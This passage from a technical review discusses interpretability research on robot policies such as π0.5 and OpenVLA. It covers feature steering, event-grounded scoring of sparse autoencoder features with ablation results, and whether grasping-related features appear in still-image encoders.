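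The carrying feature could also represent a place. Its activation rises as the gripper approaches the destination. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) argue in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* that steering a single feature can't separate an object from the location where the robot found it in training. They recorded π0.5's internal activity during one task and inserted it into the action expert during another. In simulation, the robot followed the recorded task's path 99.6% of the time. In tests with a real arm, they moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres after making the recording. The arm went to the old position in all 50 trials with the recorded activity inserted, but went to the new position without it.

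Grant and colleagues conclude that this activity encodes a movement to fixed coordinates rather than a concept such as "pick up the cup". They replaced all the activity in two late layers of the action expert, whereas Swann and colleagues steered single features in PaliGemma, so both groups could be right about the parts they studied. The objection is weaker for the grasping feature because its bursts follow the grasps across different scenes. One could test the carrying feature by moving the destination and checking whether the peak in activation moves with it.

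### Scoring features against recorded movement

Swann and colleagues chose features by their activity and then interpreted them by looking at the recordings. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) instead began by finding events in the robot's movement, without using the autoencoder, and then scored every active feature against those events.

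A program approximates the path of the robot's hand with straight lines, using the fewest points that keep the lines close to the path. These points tend to fall where the movement changes, for example at a grasp or a release. The program then groups similar points from different attempts at the same task, using the camera images, the robot's state and the time elapsed. It keeps only groups with points from at least half of the attempts.

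For each point, Jin and colleagues compare a feature's activations from five steps before to five steps after with a template q, such as a brief pulse or a switch from off to on. The score is

s = max(0, q₋₅z₋₅ + … + q₀z₀ + … + q₅z₅)

where z₀ is the activation at the point itself. The values of q add up to zero, so a feature with the same activation throughout scores nothing, however strong it is. A table feature would therefore tend to score low, and a feature that switches on as the gripper closes would score high.

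They tested the scores by setting high-ranking features to zero, one at a time, and measuring how often the robot still completed its task. For comparison, they did the same with features ranked by average activation and with randomly chosen features. They used π0.5 and OpenVLA, another robot policy. The ranges cover four layers in each part of π0.5.

| Features removed | OpenVLA | π0.5, PaliGemma | π0.5, action expert |
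|---|---|---|---|
| Change at events | −19.2 points | −0.7 to −2.7 | −81.2 to −96.4 |
| Highly active near events | −4.2 | 0.0 to −2.2 | −96.2 to −96.4 |
| Highly active throughout | −4.5 | −0.2 to −2.8 | −96.2 to −96.4 |
| Random | +0.7 | −0.3 to −1.0 | −0.7 to −23.4 |

In OpenVLA, which normally succeeded 68.0% of the time, features that change at events mattered far more than features that are just very active. This is good evidence that timing helps find features the policy uses. The same advantage did not appear in π0.5. Removing one feature from its PaliGemma component hardly affected success, and in its action expert, all three rankings found features whose removal made the robot fail almost every time.

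None of this shows which action a feature represents, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the meaning of individual features remains unclear. A feature that changes at a grasp might represent the grasp, the arm slowing down or a change of direction. In OpenVLA and the action expert, removing a feature selected for one task reduced performance on a different task about as much. Many of these features therefore probably contribute to movement in general. The method also misses events that leave the arm's path unchanged, such as an object slipping from the gripper.

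### What carries over to still images

A robot policy has to close its gripper at the right moment, so its training favors features that help it track the stages of a grasp. CLIP and DINOv2 are not trained on a task that requires this tracking. π0.5 receives the robot's state and an instruction as well as images, so a grasping feature could depend partly on information that isn't in the images.

To check whether an ordinary image encoder already had similar features, Swann and colleagues trained an autoencoder on SigLIP, which had not been trained on robot data, and plotted its 15 most active features over one episode. Many were active at once, without the bursts at grasps and placements that appeared in π0.5. They conclude that those features emerge when the policy trains on robot data. One episode is limited evidence, though, and more active features for the table and the arm could have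 kept a weaker grasping feature out of the top 15.

VideoMAE's results don't transfer directly to image encoders either, because VideoMAE can compare frames. Dokme and Vishwanath's results are more relevant because they show how DINOv2, an image encoder, responds to frames of video. The low purity scores suggest that few DINOv2 features follow a single action label, at least in autoencoders of that size. DINOv2 learned without captions, so CLIP, which learned from them, might do better on the same clips.

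The comparison over time could help with still-image encoders even if the features don't carry over. One could film someone mounting a horse, run each frame through CLIP separately and record the activation of a possible riding feature. The person, the horse and the field would stay almost the same, so a horse feature should be active throughout, while a riding feature should switch on once the person is in the saddle. Repeating this with a bicycle and an elephant would test whether the feature generalizes to riding other things, and filming someone climbing onto a fence would test whether it responds only to posture.
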